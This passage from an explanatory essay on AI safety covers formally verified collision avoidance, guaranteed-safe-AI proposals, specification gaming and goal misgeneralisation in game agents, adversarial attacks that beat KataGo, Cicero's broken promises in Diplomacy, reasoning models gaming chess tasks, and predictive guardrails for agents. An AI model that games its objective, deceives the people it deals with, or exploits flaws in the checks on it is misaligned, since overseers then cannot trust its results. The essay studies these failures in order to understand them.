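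Many of the 15 billion cases were less serious, since ACAS X can correct its advice a moment later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), a fuller paper by the same team, found between 32 million and 899 million cases in which a correction might come too late, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration. The higher figure is 0.14% of the table. In one such case, the system told a pilot who was already descending at 2,000 feet per minute to keep descending. The strongest correction available was 2,500 feet per minute, too little to avoid the aircraft below, but an early instruction to climb would have worked.

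These figures are not accident rates, because the grid points aren't equally likely in real flight. The model also assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed and that the system has exact positions for both aircraft. The team calls its comparison a thorough test of the table, "but not a verification", because in flight ACAS X also uses values between the grid points. Simulation was effective too, as the developers had independently used it to find one of the unexpected behaviours in the 2016 paper.

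Later researchers relaxed the assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) proves that certain regions are safe in encounters where both pilots make their own decisions. The proofs remain useful when the table changes, because they are about how aircraft move, not about any particular version of ACAS X.

Jeannin and colleagues also suggested two ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could add a prohibitive penalty for advice outside the regions, though they would have to decide how large to make it. Alternatively, the system could use the regions as a safety filter, checking its final advice in flight and replacing any that fell outside them. The filter gives the stronger guarantee, provided that the model's assumptions hold.

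### Filters with learned parts

Engineers could write the equations for a braking car by hand, but not for a robot in a kitchen or an agent on the internet. A filter for such systems has to learn some of what it needs from data.

One approach is to learn the proof. In the braking example, the difference between the gap and the stopping distance is a *certificate*, a quantity that shows the car is safe as long as its value doesn't fall below zero. Few people could write a certificate for a neural network that controls a power grid. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme of that name, describes "neural certificates", which researchers train instead of writing by hand. A small, trusted program then checks the certificate. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because a bad certificate fails the check.

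This removes much of the work of finding a proof, but the certificate still depends on a model of how the system behaves. Suppose a car learns its braking rate on dry roads and estimates 5 m/s², with an error of at most 20%. A careful engineer would assume 4 m/s² and require a gap of 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. A 15 m gap would pass this check, but the car would crash in the rain, where the error is 50% and stopping takes 20 m. A safety margin works only if the bound on the error holds in the conditions where the system is used.

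It is also easier to prove things about single decisions than about their combined effect. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues report that researchers had verified about 50 properties of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a related system. One of these properties is that the network raises no alarm about a distant aircraft that is much slower. But whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

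A filter also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects an action. Ammann describes a design in which a monitor watches the main controller and a backup controller takes over when necessary, with a single proof covering all three. She also wants monitors that check whether new observations fit the mathematical model. A car with such a monitor might detect that its wheels are slipping and increase its following distance before it needs to stop. Bengio's predictor, used as a guardrail, is a filter of this general kind, and for an agent that works on a computer, the fallback can often be to do nothing. But the predictor provides no proof of safety unless someone can bound its errors.

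### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of assurance to very capable AI. Bengio and Russell are among the 17 authors. Their systems would have three parts besides the AI itself:

- A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what the model is unsure about.
- A *safety specification* states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
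- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade once they had a better theory of bridges. The comparison with bridges supports theory in general more than proof specifically, and engineers presumably learned part of that theory from the collapses.

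The argument for a separate world model is that people might be able to read and check it even if they can't understand the AI. Similarly, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so it is easier to check a move against the rules than to understand why the program chose it. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier approves each of its actions.

A serious objection to the proposal is that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a very capable AI, and probably too complicated for anyone to check. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model can list a range of possible behaviour without predicting what a person will do, and the verifier can require safety for the whole range. The ACAS X proofs treat the pilot this way, by allowing any climb or descent within set limits during the reaction time.

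Proving a planner safe for a range of possible human behaviour works if the range is narrow enough to leave the planner something useful to do. A car that must be safe whatever pedestrians do can't drive past a pavement, since anyone might step off it. If engineers assume that pedestrians stay on the pavement unless their light is green, the car can drive, but the proof no longer covers people who cross on red. For an AI that gives advice or negotiates, it is hard to say what a reasonable range would be.

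Another objection is that the open world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. A partial reply is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n real steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This bound shrinks quickly as n grows, as it does when LeCun applies the same formula to a language model's errors. To guarantee a 99% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.001%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. That makes each proof easier, but the risks still add up over the periods.

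Proponents also reply that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough for the plan to work, so an accurate world model must be possible in that case. This is a good answer to the claim that no such model could exist, but it doesn't show that people could obtain one they can read. The dangerous AI's model might consist of billions of learned numbers. It also needs to predict only the course of the AI's own plan, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might propose.

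Finally, proponents point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the proposal's clearest advantage over testing. An engineer who reads "braking is 5 m/s²" in a specification can ask whether that holds in rain, but a thousand successful trips on dry roads would not reveal that rain matters.

The specification may be even harder to get right. A poor definition of harm invites specification gaming, so Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it doesn't keep optimising for a higher score. They accept that nobody can yet define harm in general, but think narrower guarantees would be valuable in the meantime, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens.

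### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme to develop these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine British teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI in areas where failures are dangerous. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could be useful under such guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

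The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He saw little point in paying a team to build specialised AI for writing models and proofs when general-purpose systems would soon be able to do much of this. According to Ammann, who succeeded him as director, the programme moved £18 million from that work to software tools for verification. She wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

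The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says existing projects will finish, but the main application is now cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on proving software and hardware secure. The programme is due to end in 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to look for early success, because engineers can describe a computer program far more exactly than a street or a hospital. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. The main obstacle was the human effort each proof required, and AI can now do much of that work. But the shift to cybersecurity means that the current programme will produce less evidence on whether anyone can prove a planner safe in the physical world.

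This example gives some support to both sides of the argument about timing. The original plan depended on AI forecasts that proved wrong within two years, as advocates of waiting would expect. The work on general tools for modelling and proof survived, and faster progress made it more valuable.

ARIA (2026) describes a proof as showing that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification". As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully. In the car's case, AI could prove in seconds that the filter works for braking of 5 m/s², but someone would still have to check whether the car will ever drive in the rain.

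## What game-playing agents show about foreseeing harmful plans

The proof about the braking car fails in the rain because the engineer's model of the road is incomplete. Designers of game-playing agents rarely have this problem. The rules are fixed and written down, the game usually has a clear score, and the agent can play millions of times without hurting anyone. If people can't foresee what a planning system will do under these conditions, they will probably do worse where the rules are unknown and mistakes can hurt people.

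Not everyone accepts this inference. If LeCun was right that machines invent new strategies only in games and simple simulations, failures there are a poor guide to systems in real use. Game scores are also easy to misuse because designers wrote them to entertain people, not to instruct a machine. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that if nobody can make an agent reliable in the self-contained world of Go, doing so in open-ended settings will probably be harder still.

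### The boat that never finished

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats but earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score, assuming the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

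This is specification gaming, and the fault was in the objective. DeepMind (2020) explained it as a problem with rewards for progress, which can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". To build a reward of that kind, the designer gives every position s a value Φ(s) and pays the agent the change in value at each move. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, the total for a route of n moves is

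$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If a boat gains points for moving forward and loses the same number for going back, it gains nothing overall by circling. The targets in CoastRunners gave the boat points for reaching them but took none away when it went back, so it could raise its score by circling.

OpenAI suggested several other remedies, including training the agent to imitate people, and thought that very little human feedback might have been enough. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) presents a related method that rewards an agent for its score but keeps it close to a reference behaviour. If the reference were ordinary racing, endless circling would be far from it. The method outperformed earlier ones in realistic tests, though Byrnes's worry that such limits discourage anything new applies here too.

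Dario Amodei, who wrote the OpenAI post with Jack Clark, had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year, and the post cites it as a longer discussion of the same issue. So people at OpenAI understood this kind of failure well, but the company still chose the game for an internal benchmark without noticing that an agent could exploit its scoring.

### When a stronger agent does worse

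In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied faulty objectives systematically by writing nine of them on purpose. They used the Atari game Riverraid and three simulators, which modelled road traffic, the response to COVID and the treatment of diabetes. They trained agents on each faulty objective and scored them on the intended one. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

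In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted a short average journey time, but they rewarded the agent for a high average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars. If one car joins and the others slow down to let it in, all 20 might travel at 18 metres per second. If that car stays parked on the ramp, the other 19 can travel at 20, and the average rises to 19. Agents with smaller neural networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks learned to park on the ramp.

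Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Under five of the nine objectives, stronger agents did worse at the intended task, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have missed these abrupt changes. They were also hard to detect by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. On at least one of five tasks, each of the three detectors they report did worse than guessing or only slightly better.

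Most of the faulty objectives were positively correlated with the intended objective, so a designer who checked whether the two usually rose together would have been reassured.

However, two of the five failures are debatable, while the three in traffic are clearer. In the COVID simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because the public might resent rules imposed before visible signs of infection. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's risk, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital bills. Some governments and patients would prefer those results.

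The other four objectives did no such harm. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the game itself, although some agents exploited a bug that left the plane motionless while the game continued. The researchers had planted the faults in the objectives, but they still needed the experiment to find out which ones mattered.

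### The right score and the wrong goal

An agent can also go wrong even when its designers have written the objective correctly. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations because that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour in training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

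Training on many different levels didn't prevent this, because the coin's position never varied. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a training method that corrected the failure without any information about rewards in the new levels.

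These repairs take little effort, but the first two require knowing what to vary. A similar experiment with mazes suggests that a little variety isn't always enough. The researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, which suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, while an engineer who had read only the estimates would have expected it to stop.

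Theorists had described this kind of failure before anyone demonstrated it. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of it back to at least 2016, and they took two of their experiments from earlier proposals. Evan Hubinger suggested the idea behind the cheese maze in 2020. In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which an agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting useless keys where keys were plentiful, much as Barnett had anticipated.

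### Superhuman Go programs

Sceptics can object that these researchers caused the failures themselves, by fixing the coin's position or writing a bad objective. The Go studies are less open to this objection, because winning is the actual goal in Go and the programs already play far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

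Researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go-playing program. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training it could query KataGo's neural network to predict replies. The first version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and this version of the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

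A new attacker exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. More search helped somewhat, but a planner that misjudges a kind of position can search for a long time without detecting the error.

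The attacker itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games, starting with 0.08% of the games. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. They also built a new Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. They trained a new attacker against each of the three resulting programs.

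| Repaired program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used some version of the ring. The December 2023 program also had a new weakness, giving away two stones for no reason. The repairs worked against the attacks they were designed for and made new attacks harder to develop. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually succeed. But beginners can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, while the programs didn't learn the general idea from a great many examples.

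Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It found that agents trained by playing against themselves were fragile in seven environments, including several kinds of poker. But its attacker could remove some of the agent's available moves, which no ordinary opponent can do.

### A negotiator designed to be honest

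In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, and lying is common. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the game. A planner predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Across 40 online games, Cicero's average score was more than double that of its human opponents.

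The designers foresaw that such an agent might deceive people and took several measures to prevent this. They based each message on the move Cicero intended to make that turn. They also built a filter to remove messages that didn't match the plan, though it caught only 65% of them on a small test set. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, team member Mike Lewis said that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

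The survey *AI Deception* (2023) disputed this, accusing Cicero of premeditated deception and "bald-faced lies". In one game, Cicero, playing France, conspired with Germany to trick England. Once England believed Cicero was protecting the North Sea, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack.

Cicero was designed to make a new plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise that was accurate when Cicero made it could soon become false. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, and Cicero's messages about later turns relied on a model that imitated human players. One of its filters blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one that revealed a coming attack to its victim.

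Cicero did have a reason to keep its word, but a weak one. It chose the move a with the highest value of

$$u(a)+0.003\,\ln\tau(a)$$

where u is the expected result and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a human player would make that move after the same conversation. Suppose that τ is 90% for the promised move and 1% for a betrayal. The second term then favours the promise by 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.014. If u is a share of the final score, Cicero breaks its promise whenever doing so is worth more than about 1.4 percentage points. In effect, this is a small penalty for betrayal.

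*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) measured Cicero's honesty in 24 games with people who knew that a machine was playing. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet players judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

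Neither measure is very reliable. Only about half of the broken commitments flagged by the researchers' software were real, and players caught just five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. Cicero probably broke its word less often than people did, but more often than its designers' public statements implied. Their rule was that a message had to match Cicero's current plan, but an ally also cares whether that plan will last.

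### Planners that stay on the board

Chess and Go programs have been superhuman for years, and none is known to have tried to prevent its own shutdown. A sceptic can take this as evidence that planning ability alone doesn't make a system dangerous.

The world model of a Go program contains only stones, empty points and the rules for placing them. It doesn't include the computer the program runs on or an off switch, so the planner can't compare a plan that protects the switch with one that doesn't. The program would plan only Go moves whether or not a planner with a wider world model would be dangerous, so its behavior isn't evidence either way.

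These programs offer the sceptic some support, because they show that limiting a planner's world model and available actions is an effective guardrail even when its objective is badly wrong. The boat in the lagoon could do nothing worse than ruin a race. But these limits also make a planner less useful. A planner that models only Go stones can only play Go. Cicero needed a model of how people respond to messages in order to negotiate, and that model also made deception possible.

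Language-model agents have much wider models of the world. If one plays chess through a command line, it may be able to change more than the board. In 2025, researchers found that reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem before answering, gamed the specification in chess and tic-tac-toe. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) considered those settings toys and built eight others, none of them board games. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification in most of the eight.

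In a comparison of four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%, even though the tests differed from the training tasks. This weakens LeCun's claim that such inventions are limited to games and simple simulations, although most of the new tests were themselves simulated. The tests don't measure how often agents cheat when people use them for real work.

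### What people predicted

The cases differ in how much anyone had foreseen.

| Case | Kind of failure | Particular failure |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | predicted the same year | missed |
| Nine faulty objectives | predicted | planted, but its effects were uncertain |
| CoinRun and similar games | predicted years earlier | predicted in at least two experiments |
| Go programs | suspected from weaker agents | missed, and new versions missed after each repair |
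| Cicero | predicted and guarded against | partly missed |

In the Go case, the suspicion came from earlier work in which researchers beat simulated wrestlers and similar agents by confusing them. Those agents played worse than people, so it was reasonable to hope that greater skill would remove the weakness. KataGo's many users had studied its games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their attacker did.

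People therefore predicted the kind of failure more reliably than the particular failure. They predicted particular failures mainly where they controlled the training and could see which two goals the training failed to separate. More precise predictions also made repairs easier. The researchers who moved the coin knew what the agent had confused, and changing 2% of the levels corrected most of the problem. KataGo's developer knew that rings were dangerous but couldn't list every ring an opponent might build.

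## Whether simulators and world models reveal harm before it happens

KataGo's developer couldn't list every ring an opponent might build, but a computer can try far more situations than a person can list. This makes simulation attractive as a safety measure. If a system can predict the consequences of its actions, it or its designers could reject a harmful plan before anyone carries it out. LeCun's architecture depends on this. The opposing view is that predictions are least reliable where people most need them, for rare accidents and untried plans.

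A simulator is a world model, hand-written or learned, that stands in for the real world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates three uses, and a wrong prediction does different damage in each:

- *Training*: a system practises in the simulator or on data from it. It can keep bad habits learned from wrong predictions even after engineers stop using the simulator.
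- *Planning while running*: the system predicts the results of several plans and picks one. A wrong prediction can lead straight to a harmful action, though the next observation may correct it.
- *Testing before release*: designers run a finished system in the simulator. A wrong prediction misleads them about whether to release it.

### Small errors add up

A long prediction is a chain of short ones, so LeCun's formula for a language model's errors applies here too. If a world model gets each step right with probability 98%, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 50 steps of a prediction right is

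$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

A ten-step prediction does much better, at 82%.

Real errors aren't independent, because the model uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next. If it slightly misplaces a robot's hand at step 3, it may predict at step 10 that the hand misses a vase it would really hit. But many errors make no difference. A model can get the colour of the carpet wrong at every step without changing the robot's route. In their survey of learned world models, Wang and colleagues therefore single out the errors that change a safety decision, such as which plan looks safest.

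Replanning after every step, as in model predictive control, limits how much prediction error accumulates but doesn't make the model reliable any further ahead. If the model is reliable for ten steps and the harm comes at step 30, the planner may have no good warning until step 20, which can be too late to avoid it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists other remedies, such as predicting a compact summary of the scene instead of every pixel, or using several models and trusting them less where they disagree. It concludes that none eliminates the problem.

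### The agent that put out fireballs

Prediction also fails because a planner tends to pick the plans that its model overrates. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) provides the classic example, using a game based on Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded random play and trained a neural network to predict what happens next, including whether the agent dies. They then trained a new agent entirely inside this learned simulator.

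In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they began to form. These tricks worked only because the simulator modeled the game inaccurately. The agent also had access to the simulator's internal state, which made the errors easier to exploit.

A setting called the temperature controlled how random the simulator's predictions were. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested the agents in the real game.

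| Temperature | Average survival in the simulator | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the agent with the best simulated score had learned nothing useful. Extra randomness in the simulation made the tricks unreliable, so the agent mostly had to dodge, but too much randomness lowered the real score again. Anyone who relied on the simulated scores would have chosen one of the two worst agents. The researchers had to test the agents in the real game to find out which temperature worked.

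*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour and argues that today's large models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and can make such failures worse. A planner has fewer errors to exploit in a better world model, but it can find rarer ones if it searches more widely.

### Checking an agent's actions before it takes them

Language-model agents offer a more recent test, because a language model can act as a world model by describing what an action would do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three setups in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the first, the agent acted without such predictions. In the second, it could ask a world model for advice but did not have to follow it. In the third, the world model checked actions before the agent could take them. If it blocked one, the agent had to propose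 another, which was also checked.

The main comparison used four language models as agents, each of which also served as its own world model. The digital tasks were office workflows with rules about which tools, files and information the agent could use. The household tasks took place in a simulated home, where, for example, an agent should switch off a fan before cleaning it. The table gives scores out of 100 for the digital tasks.

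| Agent | Safety: no predictions | Safety: advice | Safety: compulsory check | Completion: no predictions | Completion: advice | Completion: compulsory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

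Compulsory checks made all four agents safer on these tasks, a better result than readers might expect from the paper's title. Gemini completed as much as before, but GPT-5.6-Terra's completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2 and GLM's fell by more than eight points. Checking also raised the average number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task.

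Advice was much less useful, and two of the agents became less safe with it. The agents asked for advice in only 25 to 47% of digital runs. After asking, they changed their next action about 90% of the time, but rarely from an unsafe action to a safe one.

Without predictions, the agents finished 78 to 99% of the household tasks, but the benchmark could confirm that they had done so safely in only 20 to 28%. Compulsory checks raised the share confirmed safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM. The share changed by less than two percentage points for the other two agents.

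The gains were uneven partly because the predictions missed many risks. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models recorded runs and asked whether the current action, or one a few steps later, would break a rule. Several had high accuracy but detected few of the dangerous actions, which is possible because most actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 100 are dangerous and a model flags only two of them, with no false alarms, it is 92% accurate despite missing the other eight.

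Several models also detected a much smaller share of the risks that arose after the first step. Part of this drop may come from the design of the test, which gave the model only the action under consideration. The model therefore had to predict the agent's next actions as well as their consequences. If a planner supplied its whole sequence of actions, the model would not have to predict them.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions to see whether their content mattered. With Qwen as the agent, they replaced the world model's explanations with irrelevant text but kept its judgements of whether each action was risky. Safety rose by another 3.5 points compared with normal checking, while completion fell by 10.5. The rise in safety is less surprising given that the risk judgements were still in place. When the researchers reversed those judgements as well, safety reached 90.1 and completion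 fell to 13.7, probably because the check now blocked most ordinary work and the agent did too little to break many rules.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and told the agent the actual result instead of a prediction. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 it reached with ordinary predictions, and its task completion was slightly lower. Since knowing the true result of the next action didn't help, a more accurate one-step prediction probably won't either.

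Some harm depends on a series of actions, and an agent can fail to act on a correct warning. In one household run, the agent tried an impossible suggestion for reducing the risk and, when that failed, took the risky action anyway. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) adds that a text-based world model's wrong predictions can let a harmful action pass the check, and that some of these errors are inherent in approximate modelling.

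### Testing robots inside a video model

Testing a robot in a simulator should be less prone to exploiting the simulator's mistakes than planning is, because a robot that finished training before the test has had no chance to learn them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team tested a two-armed robot this way. The team trained Veo, Google's video model, further on recordings of robots, then connected it to the robot's policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

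Each test began with a real picture of the scene. The policy chose its movements, Veo predicted what the robot's four cameras would show, and the policy chose its next movements from those generated pictures. This went on for eight seconds, and then a person judged whether the robot had succeeded.

The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The team also edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects for the robot to pick up, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce the success rate most and soft toys least. The correlation between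 simulated and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't mean that the simulated rates are accurate. Suppose three policies succeed in 60, 70 and 80% of real trials, and a simulator predicts 30, 40 and 50%. The correlation is 1, although every prediction is 30 percentage points too low. A company could use this simulator to find the best policy, but not to establish whether a robot injures someone once in 1,000 tasks or once in 10,000.

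Newer video models have reached higher correlations. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies. In the second test, the video model received each policy's full action sequence at the start. This makes the test easier because the policy never has to react to generated images.

A world model's errors can also be optimistic, which is worse for safety because they hide failures. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline video model sometimes showed a robot completing its task after a failed grasp. Better training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though *DreamTrue* measured this against a physics simulator, not real robots.

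These correlations may not hold for other policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. A company can create this problem itself if it tries 1,000 versions of a policy in a simulator and releases the one with the highest score, because it may select a version that benefits from the simulator's mistakes, much as training did in the Doom game.

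The DeepMind team also looked for dangerous behaviour by generating scenes that contained a hazard and keeping those where the danger depended on both the picture and the request. In one scene, the simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, it was told to close a laptop and shut it on a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. The team then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

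Finding these hazards in simulation is a success because nobody had to put a hand in front of an untested robot. But the team reports examples of hazards it found and gives no estimate of how many it missed. It also acknowledges that Veo has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. Poor predictions of contact are a serious weakness in a safety test, since robots do much of their damage by touching things.

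### The sim-to-real gap

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the physical world. One form of it arises in video models because their training data shows how things look but contains little about weight, friction or force. An empty box and a box full of books can look identical, and a robot that handles them the same way may drop one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports that video models have continued to make errors about physical laws even as their pictures have improved, so a realistic picture is weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

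In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined scenes, mostly of traffic, from six video generators. In one scene, a car suddenly appeared from behind a truck, and in another, traffic lights floated in the air. On a scale where 4 means realistic, the generators averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. AI models assigned the scores, which Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues consider less reliable than human judgement. The video generators are also now one or two generations old.

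MagicDriveDiT scored highest in Baraldi and colleagues' comparison, although it can make clips of 129 frames and they had expected longer videos to contain more errors. Panacea, which makes clips of only eight frames, fit that expectation with a fairly good score of 2.6. MagicDriveDiT receives extra information about where objects are, so the comparison suggests that good information about the scene can make up for some of the difficulty of a longer prediction.

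Engineers have several ways to narrow the gap. They can measure real quantities such as friction and put them into the simulator, or keep correcting the simulator with results from the real robot. They can also use domain randomisation, which trains the robot under many simulated conditions so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Ha and Schmidhuber's extra randomness worked in a similar way. But engineers can vary only the conditions they think of. If they change the floor's friction thousands of times but always keep the floor level, they may learn nothing about what the robot does on a slope.

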